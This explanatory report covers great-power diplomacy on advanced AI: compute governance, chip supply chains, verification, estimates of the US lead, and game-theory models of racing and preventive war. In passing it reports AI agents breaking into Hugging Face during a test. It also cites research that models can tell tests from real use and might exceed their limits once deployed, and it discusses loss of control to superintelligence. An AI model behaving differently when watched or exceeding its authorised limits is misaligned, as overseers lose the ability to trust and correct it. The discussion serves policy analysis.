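# Great-power diplomacy, treaties, verification and crisis management for advanced AI

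## The basic terms of AI diplomacy

Diplomacy on advanced AI is the attempt by rival states, above all the United States and China, to limit the dangers that the most capable AI systems create between them. "Advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the successors their developers expect to build. US officials have called these systems "super intelligence", or SI, since September 2026. That month, after a summit, the two governments agreed to keep talking about these systems and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents, the US broadcaster VOA reported. A treaty between the two countries to limit advanced AI, with or without inspectors, exists only as a proposal.

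AI models are hard to limit partly because they are files, which satellites can't photograph the way they can missiles. Most proposals therefore aim to limit the computing hardware used to produce the models.

### Models and the machinery behind them

The file holds the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training means finding good values for them. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers first train the model on a large and varied body of text, mostly from the internet (pre-training), and then on narrower data and tasks (post-training).

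The balance between these two stages has changed fast. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing falls from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rises from about 5% to 55%. A rule that counted only pre-training would now miss most of the work that goes into a new model.

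Inference means using the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer users' questions. The same chips can usually do both training and inference, so it is hard to tell from outside which one a data centre is doing.

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called "open-weight". Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. No government can recall a model once copies are on thousands of private machines.

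Compute means both the calculation that goes into training or running a model and the hardware that does it. The calculation is measured in FLOP, with one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of these operations at once. One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Analysts measure the world's mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. A data centre is the building that houses the chips, with the power supply, cooling and cabling that let thousands of them work on one job.

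The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 chip does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format used for training. Ten thousand H100s sustaining 40% of that speed would do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and exceed the EU's threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Research on international agreements mostly concerns computing on this scale or above. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, which excludes smaller users.

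AI diplomacy focuses on compute rather than data or code because compute is harder to move. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a piece by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours whose presenter favours caution even if it slows progress, describes an example from 2025. Four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. They carried the training data in suitcases, with 15 hard drives in each, and planned to fly home with the trained model. Data, code and weights all fit in luggage, while the servers stayed in Malaysia.

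Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties that set compute apart. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can refuse to sell the chips. It is quantifiable, because one can count operations. Skill has none of these properties to the same degree, because it is in people's heads and moves with them.

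Compute also seems to be the input China is short of. Qian finds that the other inputs people cite as Chinese advantages help China little. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries pre-train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

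Compute is still an imperfect proxy for capability, though. Based on computing power alone, researchers expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind American ones, but the real gap is about half that. 80,000 Hours attributes much of the difference to distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would, and this benefit doesn't show up in a count of chips. Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Ansari notes that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, and that the existing rules in Europe and those that the United States had until January 2025 rely on whatever figures developers report.

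### Who holds each step of the supply chain

The chips come out of a chain with very few links, and the United States and its partners hold most of them.

The supply chain for AI chips starts with lithography machines, which project the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced machines, and the US and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, handles the fabrication, or making, of nearly every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The chips also need very fast memory, which comes mainly from South Korean and American firms. China cannot make enough of it.

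American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. The Chinese company Huawei has a small but growing share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of Huawei's chips this year use Chinese-made memory.

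China also has leverage. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reported in October that more than 5% of the equipment and materials US chipmakers buy come from China, and that China has about 90% of the rare earths needed for chipmaking. China could hurt chipmakers anywhere by withholding these metals. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in the semiconductor supply chain as the United States, so a complete break in that chain would probably hurt China more.

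The last link is the data centre. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. It estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports from the same research, in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number but a smaller share of computing power, because it depends on weaker chips. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

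These figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's shares imply an American advantage of about seven to one, whereas 80,000 Hours gives sixteen to one. Some of the difference may come from counting chips by location in one case and by owner in the other, since American companies own data centres abroad. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign chips made up roughly a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, when Washington issued a rule to restrict the practice. A future agreement would have to specify which of the three governments reports a model that a Chinese company trains on American chips in Malaysia.

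### From dialogue to verified treaty

States have several instruments for dealing with a shared danger, and each asks more of them than the one before.

A dialogue requires only that officials meet and exchange views. One example is the September 2026 arrangement that Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that its most realistic aim is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

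A confidence-building measure is a concrete step, such as a notification or an exchange of data, that reduces misunderstanding without changing either side's capabilities. The incident channel would count as one once it works. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Confidence-building measures are not sharply distinct from dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks that talks can themselves build confidence.

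A political commitment is a promise by one or more governments that is not binding under international law. Presidents Biden and Xi made one in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders can make such commitments quickly because they don't need parliamentary approval, but their successors can drop them just as quickly.

A treaty is legally binding. States usually ratify it through their constitutional procedures (in the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent), and a serious breach gives the other parties legal grounds to suspend or end it. A treaty need not include any way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. A verified treaty adds agreed ways to gather evidence on whether the parties comply, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation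 Treaty does through International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors.

This order ranks the instruments by how much they demand, but a more demanding instrument is not always more effective. A mere promise that both sides have good reason to keep may outlast a treaty that one of them wants to escape. When each side would gain by cheating, however, verification is hard to do without. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

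### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

People use the terms "monitoring", "verification" and "enforcement" loosely, which muddles proposals. Ansari uses them to sort 20 hardware mechanisms. Monitoring shows how someone is using compute. Verification establishes whether a claim of compliance is true. Enforcement constrains or penalises those who do not comply.

Suppose a data centre's operator has told a foreign inspectorate that it only runs finished models for customers. Metering the centre's power line is monitoring, which only records how much power it uses over time. Verification begins when the inspectors compare this record with the power the declared work should have used, ask about any discrepancies and decide whether they believe the operator. If they do not, any response is enforcement, such as a formal protest, sanctions or a cut in chip deliveries, and governments will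 normally decide on it.

In this example the operator is the prover, the party that must show it complies, and the inspectorate is the verifier. The centre's computing is declared compute, because the operator has reported it. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into two tasks. The first is to confirm that declared compute is what its owner claims and is used within the rules. The second is to make sure that no large amount of undeclared compute exists, whether in a known building or a hidden one. For the second task, states can also use national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, without anyone's permission.

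A verifier does not always need to detect a violation directly. Baker and colleagues note that if a party refuses to cooperate with an inspection, the others can presume it has something to hide, as states do in nuclear non-proliferation.

Some devices can both verify and enforce an agreement. A chip that keeps a tamper-proof log serves verification. If it can also shut down when a licence lapses, it serves enforcement too, and whoever controls the licences can switch off another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues urge caution with such tools and suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of them. They also warn that any kind of verification may prove compliance with the wrong limit. For example, inspectors may prove beyond doubt that a model stayed under a limit on operations, even though a different limit was needed for the danger in question.

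The technology is less developed than the terms used to describe it. Ansari judges that the hardware mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as counters on the chip that record how much it has computed, are also the least mature.

### Why governments now see a security problem

Computer security is the most immediate reason. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in an article that AI makes it easier to find and "weaponize" software flaws, naming Claude and GPT as examples. American tests support his claim about this capability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, gives models a version of the Chrome browser's web code engine with a known flaw and scores how powerful an attack they can build from it. In CAISI's *Assessment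 of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% with its outer safeguards off, and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Officials also worry about accidents, after some 700 AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face during a test in July.

The second reason is the race, especially how short the American lead is. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow their development only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. Qian lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, as one way Americans hope to widen the lead. If AI takes over more of the research, a lead of a few months could grow, which gives the side behind more cause for alarm.

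One way to measure the American lead over China is to take the best Chinese model's score and find when an American model first reached it. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14. 80,000 Hours put it at six and a half months in December 2026. CAISI, which has a stake in the comparison as an American agency, reported similar results. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to an OpenAI model from December 2025 (CAISI, 2026). In hacking skill, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026, four months older.

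Other measures make the lead look negligible. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford declared the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% early in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

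The measures in months deserve more weight than the percentage gaps, which shrink on any test that both models have nearly mastered. In CAISI's table, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, but 42% and 80% on an unpublished programming test, which no developer could have trained on. Kimi K3 also looked further behind on closer inspection. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the frontier at hacking, and it fell from third in July to ninth by mid-September on the general ranking, behind newer American models. The American lead at the end of 2026 is therefore probably six to eight months between released models. It may grow to nine months as the United States tightens its controls on chips and distillation, according to Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under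 threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

Half a year may or may not be a big lead. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be to feel safe slowing down, and none of them had a clear answer.

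## How security analysis differs from technical and ethical approaches

Security analysts study what rival governments will do given what each can see and fear. Engineers and ethicists study the same AI systems and worry about some of the same disasters, but they look for different things. For example, how big a lead in AI is enough depends on what Beijing would do with the time if Washington slowed down, and on how much each government fears the other. A laboratory test could not settle that.

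| | Technical | Ethical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | The AI system | The people it affects and those responsible for it | Rival governments |
| Central question | Does it behave as its makers intended? | What may its users do to others, and who answers for it? | What will the other side do? |
| Evidence | Tests, simulated attacks, study of the model's inner workings | Law, moral argument, records of harm | Intelligence, known capabilities, past crises |
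| Success | The system does what it should, even in situations nobody tested | Nobody suffers unjustified harm without redress | No government has reason to attack or to rush |

The technical question is much the same in Beijing as in San Francisco, which may be why people in different countries can work on it together more easily. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes significant cooperation between American and Chinese academics, and some between companies, at a time when the two governments cooperated little.

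### A model that can break into most networks

Suppose a state has trained a model that can break into most of the world's computer networks, and its rival doesn't know. The government can deploy the model, lock it away or tell the rival that it exists.

Engineers would want to keep the model isolated until they knew whether it attacks only the targets it is given, stops on command and is secure against theft. They might then deploy it on a closed network to find flaws in the country's own software. Testing would still leave some doubt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that training rewards a model for what it does while leaving its reasons largely unknown, and that leading systems can often tell a test from real use. A model that stayed within its limits in a thousand trials might still exceed them on the open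 internet. Engineers have little to offer on whether to tell the rival about the model, because it will behave the same either way.

An ethicist would start with the people who depend on the networks. Some networks run hospitals and waterworks, many of them in countries with no part in the rivalry. If the state attacks one and patients die, an identifiable person should be accountable for the order. Locking the model away can also do harm. If the state has already used it to find flaws in hospital software, every hospital with that software stays exposed until someone tells the manufacturer. The ethicist would probably want the state to use the model to fix flaws and share the fixes with everyone, including the rival.

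For a security analyst, much depends on what the rival can find out. Suppose the state secretly uses the model to spy. If the rival discovers an intruder in its military network, it can't tell whether the intruder is there to read messages or to disable weapons in a war, so it will plan for the worse case. If it discovers nothing, it may be in even more danger. Rendall and colleagues warn that because cyberattacks can be hidden, a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that the other side is already inside its systems. Both governments might then go to war expecting to win.

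Locking the model away avoids this, but the rival can't see that the state has done so. If a spy reports that the model exists, the rival may assume that the state is saving it for an attack.

The state could calm its rival by telling it about the network-breaking model, particularly if the state also hands over a list of flaws to repair. But the state would lose its advantage by sharing the list, and even an announcement alone would reveal that such a model is possible, which would probably make the rival try harder to build one. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which does extra computation before it answers. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months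 later.

All three approaches give reasons not to deploy an untested model. If the model got into a rival country's power grid, engineers would see a malfunction, ethicists would see victims and no clear culprit, and security analysts would worry that the rival would probably see an attack. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a private company. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have had only American assurances that nobody ordered it.

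Technical, ethical and security analysis also all give reasons for using the model to repair software, but their conclusions begin to differ here. A state that repairs only its own networks becomes harder to retaliate against, so its rival may read the repairs as preparation for an attack. Sharing the repairs avoids that problem, but each published repair shows attackers where the hole was, which leaves anyone slow to install it worse off.

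The conflict is sharpest over openness. The rival would need evidence that the model is locked away, such as access to the data centre's records or the model itself. The same access would help a thief copy the weights. Baker and colleagues hope to ease this conflict with devices, vetted by both sides, that would check records confidentially. Many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to fool them. Until they have been built and tested, a state that wants its rival's trust has to risk exposing some of its secrets.

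### What each approach misses

Engineers can make an AI system fully reliable without making a rival state any less afraid of it. A model built to attack computer networks is a better weapon if it hits only authorised targets. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests, and they think the resulting contest for power could end in catastrophe even if every system does what its makers want. Perfect verification doesn't remove this problem, because a treaty that limited only the size of training runs might still allow a model built for such attacks.

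A government can conclude from ethical arguments that it should hold back and still not know how to make its rival do the same. Baker and colleagues note that for some risks, restraint by one state alone barely reduces the danger. If the state in the example deletes its model, hospitals are no safer from a similar model that the rival builds. An ethicist can fairly reply that some acts are wrong whatever the rival does, but the government still has to deal with the rival.

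Security analysts tend to assume that AI will follow instructions. Rendall and colleagues complain that scholars of international relations have overwhelmingly studied AI confined to particular tasks. They call any analysis that ignores the possible loss of control over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "drastically incomplete". The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define something that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

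This blind spot now affects policy. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and those of the people it serves. Hegseth may be right about a particular system, but studying rival governments could not show it, because the risk from imperfect alignment depends on how the system behaves. The same reasoning can undermine ethical limits. Chatham House (2023) warned that states might side-step them entirely if they judged an advantage urgent enough.

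### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think security analysis can worsen the danger by describing AI development as an arms race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) made an early version of this objection. It assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including pressure to cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict.

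Arbel and Tokson explain how the narrative of a race could produce one. One state invests heavily because it fears falling behind. Its rival can't distinguish this from a bid for dominance, so it invests too, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry. Scholars call this a security dilemma, in which measures that each side considers defensive leave both less secure. When a government announces a race for "global dominance", as the White House did in its 2025 AI Action Plan, its rivals can more easily assume hostile intent. Contributors to a Cambridge anthology hold that the framing's accuracy matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

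In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. They found that most influential policy advisers in Beijing doubted AGI was imminent, and that the government's priority was to spread AI through the economy. They saw no sign of a large state project to build AGI. In his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

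Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, adds evidence from 2026. China's five-year plan, released in March, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has not tried to concentrate its computing power in one project. The article also describes what American companies gained from the story of a race. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website opposing a Californian bill to require safety tests, on the ground that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

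The effect on regulation is the best-documented part of the objection. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use the race to hold back domestic rules and limit international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. Baker and colleagues report a similar pattern in China, where the government retreated from stricter safety proposals amid discussion that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

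There is much less evidence that American talk has made China race. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That single remark is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Beijing spent more or regulated less as a result. American limits on chip sales have probably influenced Beijing more than American speeches have. Rendall and colleagues say only that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

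The usual reply is that the competition exists whatever anyone calls it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits. Some advocates of racing go further. They argue, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage, so a race is inevitable and attempts at cooperation may be dangerously naive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also argued that a healthy American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, partly because he assumed that Washington would choose to use its lead that way.

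The critics concede part of the reply. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that rivalry over AI is inevitable for now. China's apparent restraint may also be due to limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that a bet on sheer computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, Beijing could become more ambitious once it has more chips.

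The two sides disagree mainly about whether the contest has an end point. Arbel and Tokson think it has none, because discoveries leak so quickly that a leader could win for good only by conquering or permanently disabling its rival. They allow one possible exception, an AI system that improves itself at an exponential rate, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues take that possibility more seriously, and it strengthens their opposition to racing because the AI itself might win.

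Ó hÉigeartaigh probably has the stronger argument so far about China's aims. But changing the vocabulary would do little to help the state with the network-breaking model, because its rival would fear the model whatever it was called.

### Smaller states and civilians

Most of this argument, on both sides, is about the United States and China. But *The Algorithms of August* (2018), published by the American security think tank CNAS, predicted many AI arms races, involving many countries and sometimes violent groups, because the technology has so many uses. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes current AI governance as fragmented and under-representative, particularly because of the US-China rivalry.

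The example shows what smaller states could lose, since "most networks" includes those of Kenya and Brazil. The United States and China could agree never to use such a model on each other, which would make both safer but leave every other country a permitted target. A defender of the two-power approach can answer that restraint between them would protect other countries too, because the two have about four-fifths of the world's AI compute. This is a good answer for accidents and runaway systems, which endanger everyone, but not for deliberate attacks on third countries unless the agreement also forbids those.

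Security analysis can overlook civilians even when they live in one of the two powers. An analyst asks whether a blackout would provoke retaliation, and may consider a hospital's patients only because harm to them could affect their government's response. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a related complaint about talk of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. It argues that people in neighbourhoods targeted by automated weapons are suffering now, while attention, money and even regulation increasingly go to a superintelligence that remains theoretical. Arbel and Tokson report that both Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission.

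## Why rival states race, and when they can agree

Two governments can both prefer restraint and still race, because each has to guess what the other will do. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the best-known account of this dilemma, traces it to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce their promises. Inside a country, people can protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. But before 1914, any British fleet strong enough to protect Britain's shipping could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

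Governments make the problem worse when they assume that others can see their good intentions. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. By that reasoning, any Soviet protest was a sign of aggressive intent. Jervis also warns against the opposite mistake of taking an aggressor for a state with limited aims, which a government can make even if it understands the security dilemma. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War began.

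### How much trust restraint takes

Suppose two states each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race towards more capable AI or to hold back. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one state, and the other state faces the same ones.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both restrain, which gives each a payoff of 4. A state that races gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival also races, while a state that restrains gets 0 if its rival races. If a state expects its rival to restrain with probability q, restraint is worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if q is above 2/3. A government that is 60% sure its rival will restrain should race. If the rival is equally unsure, it races too, and each gets 2 instead of 4.

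Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. Jervis describes several ways to make cooperation more likely in such a game. One is to reduce the harm betrayal does to its victim. If the payoff for restraining alone were 1 instead of 0, the required probability would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Another is to split a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats on one.

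Governments sometimes don't consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building after working out what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, or if both did, but he left out the case in which neither did.

Now suppose racing alone is worth 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3q on average, which is more than 4q whatever the value of q. Even a state certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing, so reassurance doesn't help. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and an agreement can work only if it changes the payoffs, for example by penalizing a state that races.

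Rival states have more reason to hold back when they expect to deal with each other again. If each state gets 4 per round when both hold back, 2 when both race, and 5 when it races alone, a state that races alone gains 1 in that round. But if its rival then races in every later round, it loses 2 each time. A state that cares about the future may hold back for that reason alone. This stops working if a state could win the contest for good by racing once, because its rival would have no later rounds in which to punish it.

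Much of the recent argument about an AI race is about these payoffs. Arbel and Tokson expect no final winner, which would put the reward for racing alone at 3 or less. The advocates of racing described in *The Manhattan Trap* expect a decisive military advantage, which would make that reward 5 or far more. Rendall and colleagues fear that the AI itself might win, a risk that lowers the payoff from racing for everyone.

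Fear of AI helps states agree only up to a point. If racing alone were still worth 5 to a state, but a race between the two were worse for it than restraining alone, the game would become what Jervis and others call Chicken. Each state would then back down if it were sure the other would race. Each therefore has a reason to appear committed to racing, and two governments that dread a race could still start one by bluffing.

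### Cutting corners on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would give up for speed. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

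A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

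Their most surprising result is that knowledge can raise the risk. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |

A team that doesn't know any team's strength, including its own, can't tell whether the race is close. Cutting safety makes it only slightly more likely to win, and adds risk in every case where it would have won anyway. When every team knows how strong they all are, the leader can cut safety just enough to make it pointless for the second team to compete. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 therefore means a 70% chance of disaster, and a smaller lead makes disaster more likely.

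More knowledge does not always increase the risk, as the second row shows. A team that knows only that it is weak may take risks without knowing whether it needs to. If the teams are less hostile and capability counts for less, letting them see each other's strength can make the race safer. In this model, reducing enmity always lowers the risk, and so does making success depend more on skill than on skipping precautions.

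These results depend on the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that every team is equally hostile to every other. The model also assumes that nobody can observe a rival's precautions or make a deal about them. An inspector who confirmed that both sides were taking precautions would supply information that the model leaves out, so the paper should not be read as an argument against verification. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust and that teams could agree to leave the equilibrium.

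The model gives a reason to design inspections that reveal compliance without revealing who is ahead. But it is too late to keep everyone ignorant. In 2013 it was reasonable to say that AI researchers didn't know how close they were. Today anyone can compare released AI systems on public tests, and the half-year gap between American and Chinese systems looks more like the close race that is dangerous in the model than a comfortable lead.

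### When waiting is worse than fighting

A race can also lead to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight even though war destroys part of what they are fighting over, which means some peaceful division would leave both better off. One answer is that states hide their strength and resolve, and bluff. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides may prefer a bargain to war but one of them can't credibly promise to keep it.

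A simple version has two periods, and in each the states divide a prize worth 1. One state is strong now but expects to become weaker. If it fights now, it wins with probability p, takes both prizes if it wins, and pays a cost c, so attacking is worth 2p − c. If it waits, the most it can get now is the whole of the first prize. In the second period its chance of winning a war will be only p', at a cost of c', and the rival will have no reason to offer it more than that war would be worth. Waiting therefore yields at most 1 + p' − c'. The declining state attacks if

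2p − c > 1 + p' − c'.

Suppose a state's chance of winning a war is 0.8 now (p) and 0.2 later (p'), and the costs of fighting are 0.2 now and 0.1 later. Attacking now is worth 1.4 to the state and waiting is worth at most 1.1, so it attacks.

A peaceful deal would have been better for both. The rising state could give up all of today's prize and promise 0.4 of tomorrow's, which would match the 1.4 the declining state expects from war and avoid the destruction. But tomorrow the rising state will have to concede only 0.1, and nobody can make it hand over the other 0.3.

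Powell (2006) traced several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. One kind arises when states bargain over something that will affect their strength in the next round, such as the Golan Heights. AI chips may be another example. A country that gives them up in a settlement may be weaker in the next negotiation, so it has reason to refuse terms it would otherwise accept.

The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state that is close to building superintelligence. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk that a rival will attack pre-emptively. Whether this is right depends on how fast AI could shift power and how strong the rival is to begin with.

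In the example, the state attacks only if its chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to below 0.5. A state that is evenly matched now would not attack even if it expected to have no chance later. China probably does not have a 0.8 chance of defeating the United States, so on these numbers it would wait.

The danger grows if the future matters more than the present. If superintelligence would decide who controls everything afterwards, for example, the second prize might be worth 10. An evenly matched state would then attack now if it expected its chance of winning to fall below 0.44, a drop of only six percentage points. But if war would cost more than both prizes together, as a nuclear war might, no expected decline would make an attack worthwhile. A government might then choose something short of war, such as sabotaging its rival's data centres.

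There are good reasons to doubt that AI could move p from 0.8 to 0.2 in a few months. Armies need time to turn a better model into better weapons and tactics, rivals copy discoveries quickly, and a country whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack can still retaliate. AI that speeds up its own development might overcome some of these obstacles, and past experience cannot rule that out. A sudden shift in power still seems less likely than a gradual one. But a government decides whether to attack based on what it expects, and exaggerated claims about superintelligence could frighten it as much as accurate ones.

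A declining state also has to know whether its rival is arming. Political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that preventive wars happen only when the declining state can't see this clearly. With a clear view, it could threaten certain punishment and would not have to fight.

### How likely detection has to be

Cheating on an agreement is a gamble. Suppose a state that has promised restraint trains a forbidden model in secret. It gains G if nobody finds out and loses L if somebody does. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth (1 − d)G − dL on average. This is negative, and cheating is a bad bet, when

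d > G/(G + L).

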